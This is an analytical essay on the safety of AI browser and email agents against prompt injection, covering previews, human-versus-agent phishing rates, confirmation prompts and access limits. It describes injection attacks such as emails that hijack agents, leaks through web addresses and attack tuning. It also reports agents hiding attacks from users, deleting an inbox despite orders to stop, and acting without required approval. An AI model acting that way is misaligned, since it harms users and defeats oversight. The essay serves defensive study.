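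Google has been the slowest to widen access to its browser agent. In September 2025 it opened Gemini in Chrome to users who didn't pay, but held back the agent, according to 9to5Google's *Upgraded Gemini in Chrome rolling out to free users* (2025). Four months later, Tabriz's *The new era of browsing* announced the agent, auto browse, for American subscribers. It was still limited to them when it reached Android in August 2026, according to Dsilva's *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (2026). The agent's powers have grown faster than its audience. Coimbra and Dsilva's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (2026) announced that Spark, Google's background agent, could use auto browse with the user's logins and saved passwords if the user allowed it.

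### What a clean preview can prove

Suppose a preview ends without a single hijacking in *n* sessions. If each session has the same independent chance *r* of a hijacking, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

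If 1,000 people use an agent once a day for 30 days, *n* is 30,000 and the bound is 1 in 10,000. At the 10 million tasks a day in the earlier invented example, that bound would allow up to 1,000 hijackings a day. Lowering that to one a day would take 30 million clean sessions, which the same 1,000 people would need 82 years to complete.

The bound also requires the vendor to notice every hijacking. If the vendor notices only one in ten, 30,000 apparently clean sessions give a bound of 1 in 1,000.

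A bigger difficulty is that *r* combines the share of sessions that contain an attack with the share of attacks that succeed. When attacks are rare, a clean preview is weak evidence that the agent resists them, because there may have been none to resist. If one session in 100,000 contains an attack, 30,000 sessions will contain 0.3 attacks on average. An agent that obeyed every injection it read would then have about a 74% chance of finishing the preview without a hijacking, and one that obeyed 11.2% of them would have about a 97% chance.

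Attackers also have more reason to target an agent when more people use it, so the share of sessions that include an attack won't stay the same after launch. Suppose there are a billion email users and an attacker writes to a million of them at random. If 1,000 people have the agent, on average one of them gets the email, and at an 11.2% success rate the attacker can expect about 0.1 hijackings. If 10 million people have it, about 10,000 of them get the email, and even at a 0.5% success rate the attacker can expect 50 hijackings. That is about 450 times as many from the same email, even though each attempt is about 22 times less likely to succeed.

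The 3/*n* bound fails for prompt injection because it assumes that sessions after launch resemble those in the preview, and attacks can become more common once criminals notice the product. The bound works reasonably well for ordinary faults, such as an agent booking the wrong date, because criminals' attention doesn't make them more common. OpenAI warned at the Atlas launch that its safeguards would not stop every attack that emerges "as AI agents grow in popularity".

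A vendor could learn more by sending harmless injections to users who had agreed to it, much as employers send staff fake phishing emails. If 600 such injections all failed, the same formula would put the success rate for attacks of that kind below 0.5%. Waiting for 600 real attacks would take about 60 million sessions at the invented rate. The test would still miss any attack its designers hadn't thought of, but it would try the agent in real, cluttered mailboxes.

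### What previews are good for

A small preview limits the total damage an attack can do. If one malicious email fooled every copy of an agent and each user lost $5,000, a 1,000-person pilot would lose $5 million, while 10 million users would lose $50 billion. This protection depends entirely on keeping the number of users small, so a preview that every paying customer can turn on provides little of it.

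Previews also give developers time to fix weaknesses before a wider launch. OpenAI could update Operator's injection monitor without retraining the main model. After one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the share of test injections the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. That was before release, but OpenAI could use the same method for attacks found during the preview.

Outsiders also find faults during previews, if they can get access. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, a security researcher who had paid $200 for a month's access showed that the agent could leak a user's data. The fee was a small obstacle for a volunteer and would be a smaller one for a criminal who expected to make money.

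Brave found a fault during Comet's limited preview, but Perplexity didn't wait long enough before opening the browser to everyone. Brave reported the account takeover attack to Perplexity 16 days after the limited release, when relatively few people had Comet. Brave found the fixes incomplete, but Perplexity still made Comet free to all on 2 October, with millions of people on the waitlist, according to PPC Land.

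### Volunteers or keen customers?

Early users have at least agreed to try something experimental, which makes a limited preview morally different from switching an agent on in everybody's browser. How much their agreement matters depends on what they understood. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) lists the Max plan at $100 or $200 a month. Someone who pays that probably uses AI a lot and may know how it behaves better than most people. But subscribers don't need to know anything about prompt injection to sign up, and heavy users may also have more to lose, such as company accounts and customers' files.

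Anthropic's request for testers without sensitive setups was a better filter than price because it concerned what an attacker could reach, but it was much harder to maintain as the audience grew. By December 2025 the extension was open to businesses, whose administrators could decide whether to enable it for their employees. It is off by default on Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, so someone in the company has to choose to turn it on.

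Perplexity's waitlist doesn't seem to have selected for cautious users. In *When my browser booked dinner and emailed my husband*, Nicoud quotes Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, comparing demand for invitations to the early days of Gmail. At OpenAI, James Sun credited Atlas users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser" with teaching the company lessons for Atlas's successor. That may describe early adopters accurately, but trusting a new browser on faith is very different from giving informed consent to its risks.

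Consent can also go out of date. People who joined the Claude pilot in August 2025 agreed to try an agent that, in its recommended mode, asked before taking high-risk actions. A year later, automatic approval was the default, and Anthropic told users they could switch it off if they preferred to approve actions themselves. The agent still asks before some costly or irreversible steps, but users who never open the settings have accepted the change without actively choosing it.

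### Rules for widening access

None of these vendors announced a measurable condition for letting more people in, or any condition for reducing access again. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) promised wider access "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale". Google's launch post gave no condition for expanding access, and Perplexity talked about how fast it could send out invitations.

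A useful rule could be short. A vendor might promise to stay at 1,000 users until fewer than 0.5% of planted attacks succeed, to repeat the test whenever the agent gains a new ability, and to add no users while an outsider can still take over a user's account. The last condition would have required Perplexity to show that Brave's attack no longer worked before it opened Comet to everyone.

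## Is being no easier to fool than a person good enough?

A vendor that wants a measurable condition for release could require that attackers fool its agent no more often than they fool a person. Employers know that phishing (messages that trick readers into giving up a password or opening something harmful) will fool some of their staff, and they let everyone use email anyway, so the same failure rate might seem acceptable in an agent. This argument assumes that we accept the human risk willingly, and that an agent with the same failure rate adds no more risk than a person does.

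OpenAI comes closest to arguing that it is good enough for an agent to be no easier to fool than a person, though it never states the argument in full. Its help page *Understanding prompt injections* calls injection "a type of social engineering attack" and likens it to phishing. In a December 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI said it wants users to trust an agent "the way you'd trust a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Three months later, it added that it expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, though such a model won't always be practical or affordable. A security-aware colleague is a higher standard than the average employee, but much harder to measure.

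### How often does phishing fool people?

The best figures come from employers that sent fake phishing emails to their own staff. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a study from ETH Zurich, followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months. Each received eight fake emails among their ordinary mail. Staff clicked on 5.67% of these emails, and 4.14% of the emails led to something dangerous, such as entering a password. By the end, 32% of the employees had clicked at least once.

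In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months and counted any click as a failure. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. In the first month 9.7% of staff failed, and by the end of the eighth month 56% had failed at least once.

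How often people are fooled depends on the email, so there is no single human rate to match. If an agent obeyed 5% of malicious emails, its vendor could cite the vacation email to claim that people are fooled six times as often as the agent, while a critic could cite the Outlook email to claim that the agent is fooled nearly three times as often as people.

Training hardly changes these rates. At San Diego it reduced failures by an average of 1.7 percentage points, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. In the ETH Zurich study, the half of the staff who got a voluntary training page after a mistake took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 for the other half. Warnings at the top of suspicious emails worked much better. Staff who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for an equally large group that saw short warnings and 893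 for one that saw detailed warnings.

### Agents and people facing the same tricks

Direct comparisons of agents and people are rare, and the two most useful ones test dark patterns rather than injections. A dark pattern is a web design that steers visitors into choices they don't want, for example by ticking the box for expensive delivery in advance.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested people and six agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 taken from real websites. The tricks in the generated tasks worked on people 31% of the time and on the agents 60% to 79% of the time. The researchers had first tried these tasks on an agent and used the results to make the tricks harder, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap was also large on the real websites, where the tricks worked on people 33% of the time and on the agents 55% to 71%. False signs of popularity, such as made-up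 reviews, were especially effective on agents.

Guo, Yuan and colleagues found almost no gap between people and agents in *SusBench* (2025), which added dark patterns to 55 real websites. The 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of them, and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The participants were young, well educated and regular online shoppers, so they were probably harder to fool than most people. Depending on the test, agents in 2025 looked either twice as easy to fool as people or about as easy.

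Newer studies use better attacks but don't test people for comparison. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 363 rebuilt scam websites, originally made to deceive humans. The sites fooled agents running on six recent models in 11% to 35% of cases. The agents paid in 28% of the scams that asked for money, and one paid a 200-rouble fee to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus. They gave up passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet in only 2% of the scams that asked for those.

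A security-aware colleague who noticed a risk would usually ask before going ahead, but these agents often didn't. In 220 of the 492 cases where a scam worked, the agent had noted a specific risk beforehand. In 164 of those, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, not in its messages.

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan think this ability to stop and reconsider is one of the main things models lack. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, they imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse or ask the boss. They call current models "far more gullible than people", though they also describe a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. Their view that models are more gullible fits the results of *DECEPTICON*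 much better than those of *SusBench*.

Litvak's *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) makes a more extreme comparison, between human phishing rates of about 9% to 20% and email agents' failure rates of more than 97%. But the researcher deliberately tuned the agents' instructions to make them fail, so the result compares ordinary people with agents at their worst.

### One message, 10,000 mailboxes

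Even if agents and people had the same average failure rate, the damage could be distributed very differently. Suppose an attacker sends one message to 10,000 people, each with a 2% chance of being fooled. The average would be 200 victims, and if people decide independently, the number will nearly always fall between 170 and 230.

Now suppose 10,000 agents share one model. The message has a 2% chance of working on that model, and if it works on one copy, it works on all of them. The average is still 200 victims, but the attacker gets nothing 98% of the time and all 10,000 mailboxes the other 2%. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of victims typically strays from the average, is

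$$\sigma=\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]},$$

where *N* is the number of mailboxes, *p* is the chance that the message works on any one of them, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two mailboxes, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). In this example it is 14 when *ρ* is 0, about 440 when *ρ* is 0.1, and 1,400 when *ρ* is 1. Even a weak correlation makes a disaster much more likely.

The average stays at 200 only if the attacker sends the message without testing it. An attacker with a copy of the same agent can discard every draft that fails. If each draft has a 2% chance of working, the attacker needs about 50 on average to find one that works, and that draft could then work on almost all 10,000 mailboxes. Attackers can test emails on people too, but fewer than a third of the staff at San Diego fell for even the best lure.

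Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, show how much this rehearsal helps an attacker. All six agents they tested caught every phishing email taken from old public collections. The researchers then had a program write new emails, without crude commands to ignore previous instructions, and use each agent's responses to improve its instructions for writing the next batch. This tuning raised the score of an agent based on Qwen3.7-Plus from 0.12 to 0.95, where 1 is the worst result. Three other agents also got much worse, while those based on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash held steady. The test batches were small and no agent carried out a real action, but Tan and colleagues note that anyone with paid access to a commercial model could use the same method.

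Real agents fall somewhere between independent and identical. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) describes attacks on Jev, a system that picks from a fixed list of actions. In 506 of 510 attack cases, the attacker's choice came up equally often in each of three separate runs. That suggests a test on one copy predicts what other copies will do, at least when they receive identical input. But an attack can have a consistent success rate without working every time. The email attack in OpenAI's March post worked half the time, so it might have hijacked about 5,000 of the 10,000 agents if every user had made the same request as in the test.

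Using several vendors' models would help less than one might hope:

- Chen and colleagues tuned attacks separately for seven models, and 27.7% of the tasks fell on all seven.
- Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition with 464 attackers and 13 models, and found strategies that carried over between companies' models and across 21 of 41 scenarios.
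- In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak ones from the same company. Whether that holds for injection is an open question.

People also make similar mistakes, as the vacation email shows, but some of them notice the attack and report it. In the ETH Zurich study, staff reported the fake emails 11,035 times, more than twice as often as they fell for them. Lain and colleagues concluded that such reports could reveal a new attack within minutes. If 10,000 agents all obey a message, none of them will report it. They may also hide it, since in most of the competition's scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of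 the user's summary.

### Messages that only an agent would obey

People ignore much of their mail, while an agent sorting an inbox may read all of it. If a person opens half the messages in an inbox and an agent reads every message in the same inbox, the agent will be fooled twice as often, even if both have the same failure rate per message read.

The human failure rate on hidden text is practically zero, because people can't follow instructions they can't see. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes one such injection, a 300-word prompt in white, size-one type.

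Agents also seem to resist some tricks that work on people. The most successful emails in *AgentPhishing* posed as the next step in work already under way, such as a friendly request for an access token needed for Monday's system change. When Tan and colleagues instead used appeals to authority and urgency, which are common in ordinary phishing, agents based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every email. An agent could therefore do better than staff on a usual phishing test and still hand over the token when the request looks like part of its work.

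### Retraining everyone at once

Defenders of the comparison can reply that sharing a model also has a large advantage, because the vendor can fix every copy at once, which no employer can do for its staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that after OpenAI sent its retrained model to all Atlas users, the agent flagged the email that had earlier made it send a resignation letter, and asked the user what to do. Agents also don't get tired or rush their work.

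A simple fix can help. Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request warning that some websites may be scams. Across three models, this cut the scam success rate by 24 percentage points and the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 3 points. Vendors could quickly add a similar warning to every request.

But a fix comes too late for the first victims of a new attack, and attackers can start testing the retrained model as soon as they get it. Background agents may also read a malicious email within minutes of its arrival, whereas people read their mail over hours or days, which leaves time to warn most of them.

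### Who answers for a fooled agent?

The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the model. Users can learn to recognise scams, but only the vendor can fix the model. Treating the two as equivalent therefore shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it's fine for agents to fall for scams because people do.

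The point about learning is weak, because training achieved little in the field studies. It is also a little unfair to OpenAI, which later used the same comparison to argue that vendors should limit what a deceived agent can do. But the point about responsibility is sound. People who fall for phishing at least saw the message and made a choice, while the user of a hijacked agent may have seen nothing.

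Employers also tolerate human error partly because they have no alternative. A company can't operate unless its staff read their mail, and it uses spam filters and payment approvals because it expects them to make mistakes. It can operate without a browser agent, so it doesn't have to accept the agent's risk.

Blaming the user can be unfair even when the user is a person. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "fraud"* (2026) describes a case from luxury hotels in which attackers used a fake booking request to get into a reservations inbox and then had fraudulent refunds approved. Schneier writes that advice not to click on links "can't work when answering strangers' emails is the job", and that blaming staff becomes the convenient answer. An email agent also has to answer strangers' emails, so telling its user to be careful helps about as little.

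### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair test would give people and agents the same work in the same mailboxes, without warning the people about attacks. It would include attacks designed for each, with equal effort spent on improving both sets, and it would count failures per message received. It would report the failure rate for the worst message as well as the average, because one message can fool many agents at once. It would also include honest requests, because an agent that refuses everything can't be fooled but is useless. *ScamWorld* has 53 legitimate websites for this purpose but no human participants.

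The test should also measure losses. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) does this for agents by recording the actions they take and the money they lose. In an invented example, a person obeys 4% of malicious messages and loses $500 each time, while an agent obeys 1% but loses $5,000 each time because it acts immediately across several accounts. The expected loss per message is $20 for the person and $50 for the agent, even though the agent obeys a quarter as many. For a leaked mailbox, the test could record how many other people's messages were in it and whether anyone could undo the damage.

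Finally, people who use an agent still read their own email. If the user and the agent both read a message that has an independent 2% chance of fooling each of them, it will fool at least one of them nearly 4% of the time. But an agent that removes ordinary phishing before the user sees it could prevent more harm than it causes. An employer could test this by repeating the San Diego trial with an agent in half of the mailboxes.

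## Do confirmation prompts protect users?

Vendors can add confirmation prompts, which require the user to approve any serious action before the agent takes it. These prompts can stop an attack even after the model has begun following injected instructions, but only if they appear in time and the user reads and understands them.

### What agents ask about

OpenAI designed Atlas's agent to ask before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI's account of the resignation letter attack doesn't mention a confirmation prompt, although the agent sent an email. Google's agent is also meant to pause before payments and messages.

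Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three settings. Under "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action, and the user can deny it, allow it once or allow everything on that website. Under "Automatically approve", the default in the newer side panel, an automated check reviews each action and the user sees far fewer prompts. Under "Skip all approvals", nothing checks the actions.

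| Action | What happens in the default mode |
|---|---|
| Opening most websites, typing ordinary text | Goes ahead if the automated check finds it safe |
| Opening a financial site, downloading a file, entering sensitive information, granting an authorisation | Claude asks the user |
| Buying something, creating an account, permanently deleting emails or files | Anthropic forbids it in every mode |

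Sending an email is on neither the "ask" list nor the forbidden list, so Claude can do it without a confirmation prompt. The guide advises people to watch closely when Claude sends messages in their name, or to switch to manual approval. The forbidden list includes "completing instructions from emails or web content", but this is more of a goal than a safeguard, because Claude can't always recognise such instructions.

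An agent's settings don't always match its behaviour. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's agent mode gave them no chance to approve or deny its actions in a remote browser, including opening Gmail. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". Its stated reason was that their request implied permission. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool. A draft does little harm, but someone who chose that setting would reasonably expect a prompt.

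### What a prompt needs to stop an attack

A prompt can stop an attack only if all of these are true:

1. It appears before the harm.
2. It shows what the agent is really about to do.
3. The user is paying attention.
4. The user has enough information to judge the action.

An agent can leak data just by loading a page, so a prompt that appears only before it submits a form or sends an email can come too late. Suppose an injection makes the agent open a page on the attacker's site with a password-reset code added to the end of the web address. The browser sends that address to the attacker's server to request the page, so the attacker gets the code even if the page is blank. A prompt before every page load could prevent the leak, but the user would see many prompts and would have to spot a stolen code in a long address.

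Asking the agent in plain words to check first is weaker still, because nothing enforces the request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Some attacks never trigger a confirmation prompt because the user, rather than the agent, carries out the harmful step. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents they had compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot AI risks. Security warnings often made people trust the agent more, perhaps because the warnings made it seem open about its risks. The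 warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check.

A confirmation prompt can also be accurate and still mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has no sign that anything is wrong.

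Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people seeing each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
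| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, though the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. In the last design, the facts come from separate software that records what the agent does. This matters because a hijacked agent that writes its own confirmation prompts could describe an attack as routine work.

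Even with the best design, people approved nearly a quarter of the malicious requests. Half the requests they saw were malicious, so they had unusually good reason to be careful. In real use nearly all requests are harmless, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. The problem is older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people tend to accept consent requests that look like familiar boilerplate. They also cite a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, which found that how well browser security warnings work depends strongly on their design. So people don't ignore every warning, but they easily dismiss ones that look routine.

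The most direct evidence about agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most of the requests were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, which suggests that they think harder about some requests than others. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking the proposed code.

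Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused only about 5%.

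The testers had less to lose than most users, since they weren't working on their own projects. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval. Still, the catch rate was only 13.6%, so these problems would have to have distorted the result a lot for prompts to be a strong defence.

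Programmers' own accounts also suggest that many don't read every prompt. Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These figures may well understate the problem, since few people like to admit to carelessness.

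Yan tested 113 people without a software background, who are closer to the typical user of an email agent. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. About a third of them let the agent read private messages or bank transactions that it didn't need. The sessions were short, so fatigue probably explains few of these approvals. Some people may have liked the extra help, as 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

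Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, yet reported feeling as much in control as the other participants.

### Why careful people stop reading

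Suppose an agent shows its user 40 prompts a day, and one prompt in 20,000 comes from an attack. The user will see an attack about once every 500 days. If reading a prompt properly takes 33 seconds, as with the best design in the Hossain study, the user spends 22 minutes a day on prompts. After 200 days, there is a 67% chance that none of the 8,000 prompts was malicious. In that case, a user who approved them all without looking would have saved 73 hours without being harmed by an attack.

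Reading a prompt is worth the time only if

$$s \times g \times L > c,$$

where *s* is the share of prompts that come from attacks, *g* is how much reading raises the chance of catching one, *L* is the loss from a successful attack, and *c* is the cost of the time. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, 33 seconds cost about 28 cents. Suppose reading raises the chance of catching an attack from 5% to 75%, so *g* is 0.7. Reading is then worthwhile only if a successful attack would cost the user more than about $7,900.

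So a user who approves every prompt may be making a sensible choice rather than being lazy. But the user has little reason to consider the harm a leaked mailbox does to other people.

### Letting a model approve the actions

Anthropic has responded by asking users for confirmation less often and using automated checks more. In Claude in Chrome, a second model compares each action with the user's request, which is the same mechanism that Claude Code's auto mode uses.

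In Claude Code, Anthropic shows the second model only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the web page or the agent's explanations, so neither of those can lead it to approve a dangerous action. If a planted instruction makes the agent try to send passwords to an outside address, the second model should block the transfer because the user never requested it.

The second model works in two stages to limit false alarms. In Anthropic's early tests, a quick first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions by its own staff, and a slower second stage, which rechecked the flagged actions, reduced this to 0.4%. However, the two stages together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic wrote that the check was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

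Most people don't review carefully, though. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that people had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

Outside tests were also encouraging. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check and suggested improvements, and the check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. The equivalent automatic review in OpenAI's Codex let through 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, so automated approval can work much better in one product than another. But Trajectory Labs had developed its attacks against an older Claude model, and it didn't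 test either company's browser extension.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

### What is lost when one model checks another

The comparison with the user's request works best when the request is narrow. If a user asks for an out-of-office reply, a resignation letter obviously doesn't fit. But if the user asks the agent to answer any overnight requests for the sales figures, sending them to an attacker who asks is consistent with that request.

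A checking model that isn't given the emails also can't distinguish a recipient address that came from a customer from one that came from an attacker. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect the check from injections. In Anthropic's example, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

The browser version may have less of this protection. Anthropic's safety page says its check can see the latest screenshot, and a screenshot can include text that an attacker wrote. The same false claim could fool both models, much as false claims of authority defeated the detectors that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested. A user might catch the false claim by knowing that the colleague who supposedly approved a refund is on leave, or by phoning to ask.

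Automated approval also takes a decision away from users, but Anthropic, like Google, still holds them responsible for what the agent does. When users approved each step themselves, they could at least see what they were approving. Michael and Roesner argue that companies must be open about when a model makes permission decisions, and that users now often have to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can neither inspect nor control.

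### Predicting what the user would say

A permission system could also learn each user's preferences and answer requests on their behalf. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. For each request, participants chose whether to share a piece of data always, once, not this time or never.

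People often shared more than the task required. When the agent wrongly presented data as necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. They were more careful with obviously sensitive data, such as Social Security numbers, and sometimes refused to share it even when the task needed it.

The researchers then built a system to predict these decisions. It gave a language model the person's past choices and some background, such as age and attitudes to privacy, along with predictions based on people who had made similar choices. The system predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, but it granted access in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests, so a user who gets 40 prompts a day would still have to answer about 30.

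Predicting users' approval choices could save them some work, but it is a weak defence against prompt injection. The study measured how well the system matched people's choices, not whether those choices were safe. If a user would have believed an attacker's story, a system that predicted the user's choice correctly would approve the attacker's request.

### The case for asking rarely

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope. It also recommends that designers decide in advance how much oversight to require for payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and outgoing messages. Users already seem to take more care with such actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

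Users also have more reason to read each prompt when the agent asks less often. Suppose an automated check screens the 20,000 actions in the earlier example, has an 89% chance of catching the one attack, and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions. If the agent asks only about flagged actions, the user sees about one prompt every six days instead of 40 a day, and about one in 91 prompts comes from an attack. Reading a prompt is then worthwhile if an attack would cost more than about $36, rather than $7,900. These rates come from Anthropic's tests of coding agents and may not hold for email. The user also gets no prompt for an attack that the check misses.

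Showing users fewer prompts won't help much if they still approve unrequested actions. In one of Yan's test groups, a model handled safe actions automatically and referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved 46% of those seven. The prompts described each action in plain language but didn't show which ones went beyond the original request.

A better prompt for the resignation letter would show the full text and the chief executive's name next to the user's request for an out-of-office reply. Almost anyone would notice the mismatch. This kind of prompt is practical for a few emails a day, but not for every click. It also wouldn't stop a leak through a web address. Preventing that requires limits that don't depend on the user's decision.

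This approach is harder to apply to agents that work unattended, because the user may be asleep when a prompt appears. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows the user all the changes together. An email agent could sort the mail overnight and hold its outgoing messages until morning. That would work well for three replies, but a user with 60 to review would probably start approving them without reading them.

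## Can limits on an agent's access make it safe enough?

Vendors can also make a hijacking less harmful by giving the agent only the access its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. A limit that ordinary code enforces holds even if the model obeys an attacker and the user approves everything. In the tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, the browsers that gave their agents the least access were the safest, but their agents could also do the least.

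To compare the proposed limits, suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest invoice from a printing company and reply to its sender, confirming the amount and promising to pay on Friday. An attacker who knows the user's email address might try a forwarding attack, sending an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's contracts to the attacker. Or the attacker might pose as the printing company and send a fake invoice, which works without hidden instructions if the agent mistakes it for a real one.

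### Limits in existing products

The strictest product limit is to keep the agent out of the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in which the agent did not use the browser's existing cookies, the small files that keep people signed in. The agent could enter an account only with the user's specific approval.

Site permissions are less strict. When a user of Claude in Chrome chooses manual approval, Claude lists the websites it plans to use and must ask before visiting any others, according to Anthropic's permissions guide. Company administrators can also restrict the agent to an allowlist of sites. Organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, start with the extension switched off. Even after someone turns it on, it can't open any site until an owner allows specific sites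 or changes the default.

Vendors can also block whole categories of site. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported that Claude in Chrome's 2025 pilot blocked financial sites. Claude now asks for permission before it opens one, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked by default. Users shouldn't have to compare help pages to find out whether an agent can open their bank's site.

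Other limits restrict what the agent can do on a site. A read-only email agent can search and summarise mail but can't send any, while a draft-only agent can write a reply but leaves the user to send it.

| Limit | Invoice task | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | Impossible, because the agent can't open the mailbox | Mislead the agent on public websites |
| Permission for the webmail site only | Works | Get the contracts by email, or get a promise to pay a fake invoice |
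| No banking sites | Works | The same, and perhaps steal a password-reset link for the bank |
| Read-only email | The agent finds the invoice, and the user writes the reply | Make the agent report a fake invoice or a wrong amount |
| Draft-only email | The agent writes the reply, and the user sends it | The same, and put false or hidden text in the draft |

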